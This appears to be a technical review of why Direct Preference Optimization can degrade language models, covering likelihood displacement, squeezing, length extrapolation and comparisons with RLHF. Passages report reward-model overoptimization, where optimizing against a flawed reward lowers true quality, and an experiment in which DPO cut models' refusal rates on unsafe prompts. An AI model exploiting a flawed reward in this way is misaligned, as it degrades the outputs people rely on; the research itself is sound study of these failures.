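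The cause lies in how a language model scores tokens. The model computes a hidden state, which is a vector for the text so far, and each token has its own vector. A token's score is the dot product of the two, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the preferred and dispreferred answers are single tokens with vectors W₊ and W₋, the DPO step moves the hidden state along W₊ − W₋. The score of any other token z then changes in proportion to W_z · (W₊ − W₋).

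Suppose training changes only one feature, which measures how negative a word is: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state by 1 − 2 = −1, towards less negative words. This raises the score of "Yes" by 1 and lowers the scores of "No" by 1 and "Never" by 2. With β = 1 and starting probabilities of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10, the results are as follows.

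| Margin | DPO loss | Yes | No (preferred) | Never (dispreferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |

Subtracting the more negative word's vector from the less negative one's cancels the negative meaning they share. The difference points from the more negative word to the less negative one, and "Yes" lies furthest along that direction. Real token vectors have thousands of dimensions, but Razin and colleagues found that W₊ − W₋ often has a large component unrelated to the preferred token.

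### Similar pairs and lost refusals

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score for how similar a model's internal representations of the two responses are. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and H_l the same sum for the dispreferred one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖².

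The CHES score resembles the condition under which the preferred response loses probability, but it uses hidden states instead of gradients. The exact formula weights each product of hidden states by a coefficient that depends on the model's predictions. CHES sets all these coefficients to one because they are mostly positive in practice.

To test CHES, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by it, took sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each set separately. The higher a set's score, the more the preferred responses' log-probability fell, without exception, while in low-scoring sets it rose. Edit distance, an earlier proposal that counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement. In high-scoring pairs, the dispreferred response was often the longer one. Gradients add up over tokens, so this fits the result that g_l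 must be the longer gradient.

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could do harm in realistic training, using DPO to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts. They had each model write two responses to each prompt and labelled refusals as better than compliance. Both models already refused most of the time, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, which they used a reward model to rank. DPO instead cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

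Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the drop in refusal rates did not depend on what the reward model favored. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores (adjusted for length) raised refusal rates instead. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. Keeping more than about 15% of the pairs brought the drop back.

The refusal experiment is the clearest case in which displacement itself makes a model worse, because the responses that gained probability are easy to sort into good and bad. It is also unusual, since most pairs contained two near-identical answers. DPO often improves general chat models, and Razin and colleagues infer that displacement in those models may often be benign.

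### The squeezing effect

Lowering a response's probability can also concentrate a model's predictions on whatever was already most likely. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls this the squeezing effect. It follows from the softmax alone. If training can change each token's score independently, a step of size 1 against token k lowers k's score by 1 − π(k) and raises every other token's score by that token's own probability, so the most likely of the other tokens gains most. The table shows one such step against an unlikely token, D, and one against the most likely token, A.

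| Token | Start | After a step against D | After a step against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

D started with a probability of only 0.01, but A's probability rises by 0.10. Nearly all of that increase comes from B and C, which are not part of the training signal. A step that lowers A's probability instead spreads it over all the other responses.

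At the first token where the two responses in a pair differ, DPO's upward and downward pushes act on the same distribution. The softmax terms cancel, so if the scores can be adjusted freely, the preferred token becomes more likely, the dispreferred token becomes less likely and no squeezing occurs. The one-token likelihood displacement in Razin and colleagues' tests therefore comes from the overlap between token vectors, not from squeezing, although *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* treats "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as two names for one phenomenon. From the next token on, the two responses have different prefixes, and the predictions after the dispreferred prefix receive only the downward push. Squeezing there affects the model's ordinary output only if shared weights carry it over to other prefixes.

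To test whether squeezing occurs in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses, rephrasings of both, answers to other questions, and random sentences. Almost all of these log-probabilities fell during DPO. Rephrasings of the preferred response fell more slowly than rephrasings of the dispreferred one, as expected if training on a response has more effect on similar responses.

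Ren and Sutherland found the missing probability by recording the probability of the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred response. The total log-probability of these top choices rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. In supervised fine-tuning, the log-probability of the preferred response itself rose only from −130 to −90. Each top choice follows a prefix of the preferred response, so together they do not form a response that the model would write. The measurement shows that the predictions became more concentrated, but not that the model's answers became worse. They suggest that concentrated predictions may explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

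One experiment tested for harm by making the dispreferred responses more likely before DPO began. One model received supervised fine-tuning on both responses in each pair, and a baseline model on the preferred ones only. ChatGPT, acting as judge, preferred the first model's answers over the baseline's 47% of the time before DPO and 69% of the time after both models had four epochs of it. With Claude as judge, the rate rose from 47% to 60%. The probability of the top choices also rose more slowly in the first model. These results support the explanation, but the extra fine-tuning also gave the first model more text to learn from and a different reference policy, either of which could have helped.

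Squeezing should become stronger as training goes on, since DPO keeps making dispreferred responses less likely, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports this pattern. The factor σ(−m) counteracts this by shrinking the gradient once a pair's margin m is large, but a small β delays that protection. Suppose the log ratios of two responses differ by 50. At β = 0.1, the margin is 5 and σ(−m) is 0.007, so the gradient from this pair has almost vanished. At β = 0.01, the margin is only 0.5 and σ(−m) is still 0.38. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies vision-language models, argues that the factor is often too weak even for easy negatives, which are dispreferred responses that the model already ranks far below the preferred ones.

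Squeezing fits the early decline in the Pythia summarization runs better than explanations that need repeated training on the same pairs, because every new pair pushes down the probability of an unlikely response. It also fits the earlier and larger declines at small β. But nobody has shown that squeezing caused the decline in those runs.

Removing the downward push could make DPO generalize worse. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's upward and downward pushes and finds that the upward push drives the early changes in training, while the downward push later shapes how the model behaves outside the training distribution. The paper suggests that the downward push may be one reason DPO generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning.

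### Why preferred responses may have to fall

A falling probability for the preferred responses is not always a sign of trouble. Rafailov and colleagues give an argument for expecting it, based on the usual practice of training the reference policy on the preferred responses before DPO. If π_ref then produces responses with the same distribution as the preferred ones, their average log ratio is

E_ref[log(π_θ(y) / π_ref(y))] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ).

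The right-hand side is the negative forward KL divergence, so any change to the policy, good or bad, must lower the average log-probability of the preferred responses.

Song and colleagues object to the assumption about the reference policy because they think it more realistic that π_ref, or some other source, wrote both responses in each pair. If π_ref wrote both, only the average over all responses, preferred and dispreferred, has to be negative. The preferred responses could then gain 1 on average while the dispreferred ones lose 3. Displacement also occurs in base models with no supervised fine-tuning, so the argument can't be the only explanation. And because the identity holds for every change of policy, it doesn't show whether the responses that gain probability are better.

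In their Pythia experiments, Rafailov and colleagues compared the average implicit reward of held-out preferred responses with model quality, measured by win rate. As the implicit reward fell, the win rate first rose and then dropped. They conclude that the likelihood of preferred responses must fall somewhat for the model to improve under the usual training procedure, which is what the identity predicts if its assumption holds approximately.

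Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found a similar turning point in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* with another measure, ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher probability. Implicit reward accuracy instead compares changes relative to π_ref. When they trained Pythia-2.8B on dialogue data, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the weights moved further from their starting point, the win rate declined, although ranking accuracy kept rising and the test loss kept falling.

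Even so, DPO corrected few of the reference policy's mistakes. At the lowest validation loss, it had reversed less than 10% of the initially wrong rankings, and most of the improvement in loss came from pairs the model already ranked correctly. This is because larger errors take larger margins to reverse. If π_ref makes the dispreferred response e^c times as likely as the preferred one, the model ranks the pair correctly only once the margin exceeds βc. At β = 0.1, reversing a twofold error takes a margin of about 0.07. But two long responses can easily differ by c = 50, which takes a margin of 5 and a loss below 0.007. Gradient training therefore stops far from the optimum described in DPO's derivation, so a proof about that optimum may not apply to the trained model.

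### A better response outside the data

Song and colleagues give an example in which DPO lowers the probability of both compared responses and is right to do so. Three responses have the features

φ(y1) = (1, 0), φ(y2) = (½, ½), φ(y3) = (0, 1),

and the policy's scores are linear in these features. The reference policy gives each response a probability of 1/3. The true reward is also linear, with weights (1, 10), so the three responses are worth 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the weights as (10, 1), which would make y1 the best response and reverse the example.) Annotators compare only y1 and y2.

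According to the labels, y2 is better than y1 by 4.5. In feature space, y3 is as far beyond y2 as y2 is beyond y1, so the fitted implicit reward is also 4.5 higher for y3 than for y2. At β = 5, the optimal policy gives y1, y2 and y3 probabilities of 0.105, 0.259 and 0.636. Both y1 and y2 have lost probability, even though y2 was the preferred response, and the average reward has risen from 5.5 to 7.9. The reward rises because the shared features allow a correct inference about y3 from a comparison of two mediocre responses.

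The comparison can't show whether y3 continues the trend. The table gives the average reward for three possible values of y3 as training at β = 1 raises the log odds of y2 over y1 from 0 towards 4.5. The labels and policies are the same in all three cases.

| Log odds of y2 over y1 | Policy (y1, y2, y3) | y3 worth 10 | y3 worth 3 | y3 worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 5.50 | 3.17 | 2.17 |
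| 0.9 | (0.11, 0.26, 0.64) | 7.89 | 3.44 | 1.53 |
| 2 | (0.02, 0.12, 0.87) | 9.33 | 3.26 | 0.66 |
| 4.5 | (0.0001, 0.01, 0.99) | 9.95 | 3.03 | 0.06 |

If y3 is worth 3, quality rises and then falls below its starting point, while the loss falls throughout. Early in training, the policy mainly shifts probability away from y1, the worst response. Later it shifts probability from y2, the best response, to y3. This example reproduces the main pattern in the experiments even though its labels are correct, no pairs are repeated, and preferences need not be deterministic. The feature could be length, if annotators prefer a 40-word summary to a 20-word one but would find 60 words too long.

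Song and colleagues tested the favorable case with 100 responses, each described by 16 features, and a reward linear in those features. They drew 10,000 comparisons from the first 50 responses, which covered all 16 dimensions but did not include the best response. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning made the preferred responses in the comparisons less likely and the best response more likely. This success depended on the reward being linear in the policy's features, a condition that nobody can check for a language model.

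They also ran a version with 500 responses and no shared features, in which DPO raised the average probability of the unseen responses regardless of their quality. But with a separate score for each response, every gradient step raises one compared score and lowers another by the same amount. If all scores start equal, these steps can only increase the compared responses' total probability, so the unseen ones should have lost probability. The rise must therefore come from the starting point, the optimizer or another detail of the training, not from the loss alone.

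A theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict Song and colleagues' example, in which the probability of y3 nearly doubles at β = 5. According to the theorem, a DPO step leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if the data never include it. That can hold only if responses share no parameters, and even then normalization usually changes the probability slightly.

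### Length as a shared feature

Response length is an easy feature to extrapolate, because preferred responses are often longer and any model can represent length. To measure how closely the implicit reward follows length, Rafailov and colleagues sampled responses to held-out prompts from each trained Pythia model and fitted a straight line predicting log(π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)) from the number of tokens in y. Length explained much more of the variation in the 1B model than in the 2.8B and 6.9B models. At every size, it explained more when training kept the model closer to the reference policy (a smaller KL budget).

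One hypothesis is that a model relies more on simple features, such as length, when it has little capacity or is kept close to the reference model. Even a small dependence on length can matter. If each extra token adds 0.05 to the log ratio, training multiplies the probability of a 90-token summary relative to a 50-token one by 7.4. If the dataset contains no 90-token summaries, no comparison corrects this.

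Length can't fully explain the decline. The correlation was strongest under tight KL budgets, where quality had declined least. The log ratios are all small there, so a strong correlation need not mean a large effect. Correcting for length didn't stop the decline either. The corrected 2.8B model did better on win rates adjusted for length, but its ordinary win rates were lower than standard DPO's at small KL divergences.

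*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) offers a reason why such corrections may help less than expected. It argues that suppressing one bias in a flawed reward redirects optimization towards the others, and it extends the argument to DPO by treating the implicit reward as the flawed reward. The extension is somewhat awkward because DPO's implicit reward exists only after training and so can't be corrected beforehand. But it fits the gradient formula, in which removing length from the difference between two responses leaves their other differences in place. A model could then extrapolate along differences in confidence or formatting instead.

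### How the choice of pairs steers training

If the outcome depends on the differences between compared responses, the choice of pairs should matter as much as the choice of loss. Pan and colleagues derived how. Let π_w and π_l be the distributions of preferred and dispreferred responses in the dataset, and assume that the two responses in a pair are independent draws. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss is then

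π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · (π_w(y) / π_l(y))^(1/β).

The formula doesn't require Bradley-Terry preferences. For any two responses a and b, the pair appears with a preferred in proportion to π_w(a)π_l(b), and with b preferred in proportion to π_w(b)π_l(a). The best margin is the logarithm of the ratio of the first quantity to the second, which matches the formula.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the preferred responses limits what DPO can achieve. At β = 1, with dispreferred responses drawn from π_ref, the optimal policy reproduces π_w. But at the values of β that developers commonly use, the optimal policy is much more extreme and can favor a response that is rare among both preferred and dispreferred responses, if its ratio of preferred share to dispreferred share is high. Suppose three responses make up 60%, 39% and 1% of the preferred responses and 30%, 69.9% and 0.1% of the dispreferred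 ones, and π_ref matches the dispreferred ones. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the third response more than 99.99% of the time, because its ratio is 10, the first response's is only 2, and both are raised to the tenth power.

Their experiments support the conclusion about quality in actual training runs. They started from a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model, collected five responses to each prompt, and ranked them with a reward model. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. The model scored 12.7 before DPO.

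| Preferred / dispreferred response | UltraFeedback prompts | Open Assistant 2 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 19.6 |

Improving the preferred response raised the score by 10.7 points on UltraFeedback, whereas changing the dispreferred one moved it by at most 2.9. In a separate test with identical preferred responses, widening the quality gap within pairs added 0.8 to 1.4 points. The quality of the preferred responses also affected how much training lowered scores on IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark. On Open Assistant 2, every combination of preferred and dispreferred responses reduced the IFEval score from 74.3 to between 66.5 and 72.7, and the poorest preferred responses produced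 the lowest score.

These results don't necessarily conflict with Razin and colleagues' finding that similar pairs do harm. CHES measures similarity in the model's representations, and two responses can be equally good without being similar in content. Pan and colleagues also compared final scores, so we can't tell from their results whether better preferred responses delay when quality starts to fall.

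The source of the dispreferred responses may matter more than their quality. If the current model generates them afresh at each step, their average gradient is zero, because a model's probabilities sum to one. When β is also small, the downward push on these responses cancels on average, and Pan and colleagues prove that DPO then approximates supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses plus a KL penalty. In their experiments, the two methods scored almost the same, at 37.6 and 35.8 on UltraFeedback and 19.0 and 18.7 on Open Assistant 2.

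This agrees with Ren and Sutherland's view that squeezing comes from lowering the probability of responses the model would rarely write. The models in the refusal experiment also wrote their own training responses, but only once, before training began. As the policy changed, those responses became less typical of it, and DPO kept lowering the probability of half of them.

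## What a separate reward model changes

RLHF fits a reward model to the ranked pairs and then trains the policy against it, while DPO does both with one network. In theory, the two methods can end at the same policy, so the missing reward model can explain the decline only if something in practice makes them end at different ones.

### When DPO and RLHF reach the same policy

Azar and colleagues prove the equivalence as follows. For any reward function r, let π_r be the optimal policy under the KL penalty. By the formula for the optimal policy, the implicit rewards of π_r differ between any two responses by exactly as much as r does. The DPO loss of π_r therefore equals the Bradley-Terry loss of r, which RLHF uses to fit a reward model. Every policy that can produce the same responses as π_ref is also optimal for its own implicit reward. So if r minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss, π_r minimizes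 the DPO loss.

This holds even if preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 70% of the time and A to C only 60% of the time, which no reward function can reproduce. If all pairs are equally common, the best-fitting rewards predict 53%, 63% and 67%, respectively. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, RLHF turns those rewards into probabilities of 0.42 for A, 0.37 for B and 0.21 for C, and minimizing the DPO loss gives the same probabilities.

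The proof assumes that some finite reward function has the lowest loss. This assumption can fail because most preference datasets contain many pairs labeled only once. Even then, each reward function corresponds to one policy with the same loss. A reward model that separates two responses by 3 and a DPO policy with a margin of 3 imply the same odds between those responses. The methods can differ only if training fits the two models to different degrees, the models generalize differently or represent different functions, or the reinforcement learning stops short of its optimum.

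### Overoptimization with an explicit reward model

Researchers had measured overoptimization in RLHF before DPO existed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human annotators with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those pairs. They optimized GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models, using PPO or sampling n responses and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-n). As optimization continued, the 6-billion-parameter model's score rose and then fell.

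Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that the true score followed

d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for PPO,

where a and b depend on the reward model. The best-of-n score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For PPO, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the whole gain is gone at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

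Simple noise in the reward model can't explain why the true score eventually falls. If the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of learned reward comes with half a point of true reward on average. The true score would rise more slowly than the learned one but never fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must be distributed differently or that there are other kinds of error.

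In the Pythia summarization experiments, small models trained with DPO declined soonest. Gao and colleagues could vary the sizes of the policy and the reward model separately. Larger reward models led to higher true scores, but policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. With DPO, the policy is also the reward model, so a small policy comes with a small reward model. The early decline of the 1B Pythia models may therefore reflect a poor implicit reward more than a weak policy.

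A separate reward model clearly doesn't prevent overoptimization. It could still delay it or make it milder.

### Whether an underfitted reward model protects the policy

Azar and colleagues argue that a separate reward model helps prevent overoptimization. They observe that reward models in practice underfit unanimous labels, partly because developers regularize them, and that the resulting finite rewards keep the final policy close to π_ref. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

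A regularized reward model keeps the reward gap finite, so β still limits how far the policy moves from π_ref, consistent with the bound of 2R′/β on the KL divergence. For example, suppose one label favors the first of two responses that are equally likely under π_ref, and the reward model minimizes −log σ(m) + 0.05m², where m is the reward gap and the second term is the regularizer. The gap settles at 1.63, and the best policy gives the preferred response 84% of the time at β = 1 and 54% of the time at β = 10. Without the regularizer, the gap grows without limit and the share approaches 100% at both values of β.

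But adding 0.05m² to the DPO loss, where m is the margin of implicit rewards, gives exactly the same policies. The protection comes from the regularizer, which developers could apply to either method. A reward model's design does not keep its rewards finite. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, gradient descent drives the training loss to zero for both explicit and implicit reward models, which requires infinite reward gaps in both.

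Azar and colleagues' experiments compare DPO with IPO and include no reward model, so they do not test the argument. A direct test would fit several reward models to the same labels, each with a different amount of regularization, then train a policy against each with the same KL penalty.

The closest evidence comes from Gao and colleagues. Their labels were deterministic because the 6B model always marked the response it scored higher as better. Training a reward model for four epochs instead of one should fit such labels more closely and remove some of the protection, but the extra epochs made no difference to the true score. One epoch on four times as much data improved it substantially. This is only a partial test because most of their runs had no KL penalty, and without one the size of the rewards matters little.

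"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports a set of PPO runs with different penalty strengths. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier even though the labels were deterministic, as Azar and colleagues would expect. But the true score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. The paper warns that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Even where a reward model keeps the penalty effective, then, the only benefit may be that the policy stays closer to the reference policy.

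### Accuracy on unseen responses

An implicit reward may also be less accurate than an explicit one on responses outside the training data. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit reward models and DPO policies on the same pairs and measured how often each gave the preferred response the higher reward. They used three instruction-tuned models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and three training datasets, with three random seeds for each combination. They tested every model on held-out pairs from its own training dataset and on five other datasets.

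On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the explicit and implicit reward models were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of runs. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of runs. The implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

The other datasets differed in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also changed one at a time, using the 2B model. For new responses, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had versions of Llama-3-8B write the responses and GPT-4 rank them. For new prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The explicit model was more accurate in both cases. The test with new responses is more relevant here, because a policy that moves away from its data also produces new responses to familiar kinds of prompts.

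Even a gap of three points affected later training. Lin and colleagues had a 2B model trained with DPO write new responses, then ran further rounds of DPO on them. They ranked the responses with an explicit reward model in one version and with the DPO model's own implicit reward in the other. After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model and to 11.1% with the implicit reward. Accuracy may not be the only reason for the difference. An implicit reward has the same errors as its policy, so training on its rankings repeats them, while a separate model can correct them.

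Razin and colleagues repeated the comparison with six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and sorted the test data by how it differed from the training data. The table shows average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
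| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward models were much better when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When the subject changed, the implicit rewards did as well or better, and they were ten points better for models trained on chat. Razin and colleagues leave open the reason for that advantage.

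On held-out pairs from the training dataset, Lin and colleagues found no gap, while Razin and colleagues found one of more than ten points on UltraFeedback. The studies used different models and training settings, and Lin and colleagues averaged over three datasets, so the size of the gap probably depends on these choices. The studies' disagreement over unfamiliar data is easier to explain. In Lin and colleagues' main comparison, the unfamiliar data came from other chat, question-answering and summarization datasets, and much of the difference from the training data may be in wording.

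### Why wording matters more to an implicit reward

The difference is surprising because the two kinds of model are nearly identical. Both can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss. An explicit reward model takes a weighted sum of the entries in one hidden vector that represents the whole response, while an implicit reward model adds up log-probability ratios, one for each token.

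Razin and colleagues worked out how one gradient step on a pair changes the reward of some other response, assuming that training leaves the hidden representations fixed. For an explicit model, the change is proportional to

h · (h_w − h_l),

where h, h_w and h_l are the representations of the other response, the preferred one and the dispreferred one. If these vectors capture meaning, a paraphrase of the preferred response gains reward even if it has no words in common with it.

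For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the other response and one from a training response. Each term contains the similarity of the two contexts, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves. For tokens u and v it is

1[u = v] − π(u) − π(v) + (sum of squared probabilities),

if the next-token distribution is the same in both contexts. The first term is 1 for identical tokens and 0 otherwise. Suppose the next word is "great" with probability 0.5, "excellent" with probability 0.4 and a third word with probability 0.1. The squared probabilities add up to 0.42. If the preferred response contains "great", the coefficient for another response with "great" is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42, but for one with "excellent" it is −0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48. Training on "great" therefore lowers the reward of "excellent" in the same place. The two words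 compete for the same probability because they are interchangeable.

Razin and colleagues found an extreme form of this effect in an experiment with one-sentence answers. They trained four small models to prefer four sentences expressing agreement over four expressing disagreement. Both types of reward model then ranked the original sentences perfectly. The explicit models also ranked paraphrases perfectly, but the implicit ones were right only 2% of the time. Random guessing would be right half the time, so training had taught the implicit models to rank the paraphrases backwards.

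The paper also proves that, with one-token responses and fixed representations, an implicit reward stays at 50% accuracy on tokens absent from training. For example, if a model is trained on a single prompt to prefer "Yes" to "No", the formula gives every unseen token the same change, so "Sure" gains nothing over "Nope". This result depends on the fixed representations. When *Unintentional Unalignment* trained whole models on one-word answers, unseen words changed at different rates, and some of the largest gains went to words with the wrong meaning.

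Token-level competition can make likelihood displacement more harmful because good responses in unfamiliar wording can also lose probability. These tests show that implicit rewards make more errors on reworded text, but not that those errors cause the decline. Ranking accuracy is a poor predictor of a policy's quality, and none of the tests tracked both accuracy and win rate through the same DPO run.

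Razin and colleagues prove that a network's implicit reward can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones without the network learning to generate correct ones. This counts against another explanation for the accuracy gap, that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the same network must generate good responses as well as recognize them. An implicit reward can rate every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so correct answers with a total probability of 10^−12 would reach at most about 2 × 10^−8.

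An experiment confirmed this on a task where checking an answer is easy but finding one is hard: recognizing a route that visits every point of a graph once and returns to the start. The implicit reward was right on 99.3% of test pairs and the explicit model on 98.0%, yet the model behind the implicit reward never produced a correct route. Implicit rewards are therefore not less accurate in general. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* attributed the often worse performance of DPO policies compared with RLHF policies to checking being easier than writing. That explanation may still be right, because it concerns the quality of the policy, not the accuracy of the reward.

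### When the policy cannot express the reward

Azar and colleagues' proof lets the reward model and the policy be any functions. Gopalan and colleagues drop this assumption. They show that, with unlimited data, DPO picks the implicit reward the policy can express whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones. DPO measures closeness by a KL divergence for each pair, weighted by how often the pair appears in the data. If the policy can express the true reward, the weights make no difference. Otherwise, the result depends on how often annotators compared each pair.

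RLHF would behave differently in their three-response example, where DPO lowered the probability of the best response. The rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and the probabilities are proportional to (e^θ, e^−θ, 1), starting from θ = 0. Near that point, the average reward is about 1 − θ/3 and the KL divergence is about θ²/3, so RLHF with an accurate reward model gives a θ close to −1/(2β). DPO instead fits the reward gaps on the compared pairs. Its implicit rewards are (βθ, −βθ, 0), so comparisons between the first and third responses pull βθ towards 1, those between the first and second pull it towards −0.5, and those between the second and third pull it towards −2. The table shows the results at β = 10.

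| Method and most common comparison | βθ | Policy | Average reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RLHF, accurate reward model | −0.5 | (0.32, 0.35, 0.33) | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| DPO, first with second | −0.5 | (0.32, 0.35, 0.33) | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| DPO, all pairs equally | −0.43 | (0.32, 0.35, 0.33) | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| DPO, first with third | 1 | (0.37, 0.30, 0.33) | 0.97 | 0.94 |
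| DPO, second with third | −2 | (0.27, 0.40, 0.33) | 1.07 | 0.94 |

With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair of responses, DPO does almost as well as RLHF. With unequal numbers, it matches RLHF if most comparisons are between the first two responses. Otherwise, it moves the policy in the wrong direction or too far in the right direction. An accurate reward model avoids both errors because it represents all three rewards. RLHF's second stage then makes the compromise between them, weighting each response by how often the policy gives it.

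The advantage depends on the reward model being less limited than the policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy, RLHF and DPO reach equally good policies, even when neither can express the true reward. In the example, RLHF would reach the same answer as DPO if its reward model were restricted to (a, −a, 0) and trained on the same lopsided comparisons.

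Shi and colleagues also give two examples, one in which RLHF does better and one in which DPO does. Two responses have a reward of 1 and a third has a reward of 0, but the third's features lie exactly halfway between those of the other two. A model that is linear in these features can't score both good responses above the third. In the first example, only the policy has this limitation. If all pairs are compared equally often, the comparisons with the third response pull DPO in opposite directions and cancel, so DPO stays at the uniform reference policy, with an average reward of 0.67. At β = 0.1, RLHF with the true reward gives one of the good responses nearly all the time, so its average reward is almost 1.

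If only the reward model has the limitation, the same cancellation makes it score all three responses equally. RLHF then stays at the reference policy, while DPO splits nearly all the probability between the two good responses. Gopalan and colleagues consider the reward in the first of these examples too symmetric to be typical. They also point out that DPO only leaves the policy unchanged in that example, whereas it makes the policy worse in their own.

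To test these predictions, Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 774 million parameters to give harmless answers, and treated an existing reward model as the true reward. RLHF did better than DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward. DPO did better when they trained the whole policy but gave RLHF a reward model with only its last layers trained. These results support the theory about limited models, but they do not reproduce the offline decline because the runs used an online form of DPO.

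Shi and colleagues argue that a policy has a harder function to learn than a reward model. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy chooses one token at a time, and each choice must account for everything the reference policy might write next. Suppose that after the word "A", the reference policy is equally likely to write an ending worth 1 or one worth 0, and after "B" it always writes an ending worth 0.5. Although these rewards don't depend on β, the optimal policy must value "A" at 0.93 when β is 0.1 and at 0.51 when β is 10, because a small β lets it steer towards the better ending.

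The more complicated function can also take more data to learn. Shi and colleagues analyze two-token responses whose reward depends on only k of d features. They prove that a reward model's squared error can shrink like k log d / n with n comparisons, while the error of any DPO estimate shrinks no faster than d/n once n exceeds roughly d². With d = 1,000 and k = 10, these rates differ by a factor of about 14, ignoring constants. But the faster rate requires searching over all sets of k features, which is impractical for large d. For a practical estimator, they guarantee only a rate of √(k log d / n), which is slower than d/n at those sample sizes, so the theorem doesn't establish that ordinary reward modelling needs less data. A small experiment gives more direct support, since explicit reward models were more accurate than DPO's implicit rewards when both trained on between 1,000 and 9,000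 pairs.

Gopalan and colleagues tested their explanation with a method called AuxDPO, which gives each training response an adjustable offset to its implicit reward. A penalty is meant to limit the offsets to reward changes that would leave the RLHF policy the same. After AuxDPO training on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 39.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before training. AuxDPO raised accuracy in biology, history and law, where DPO had lowered it.

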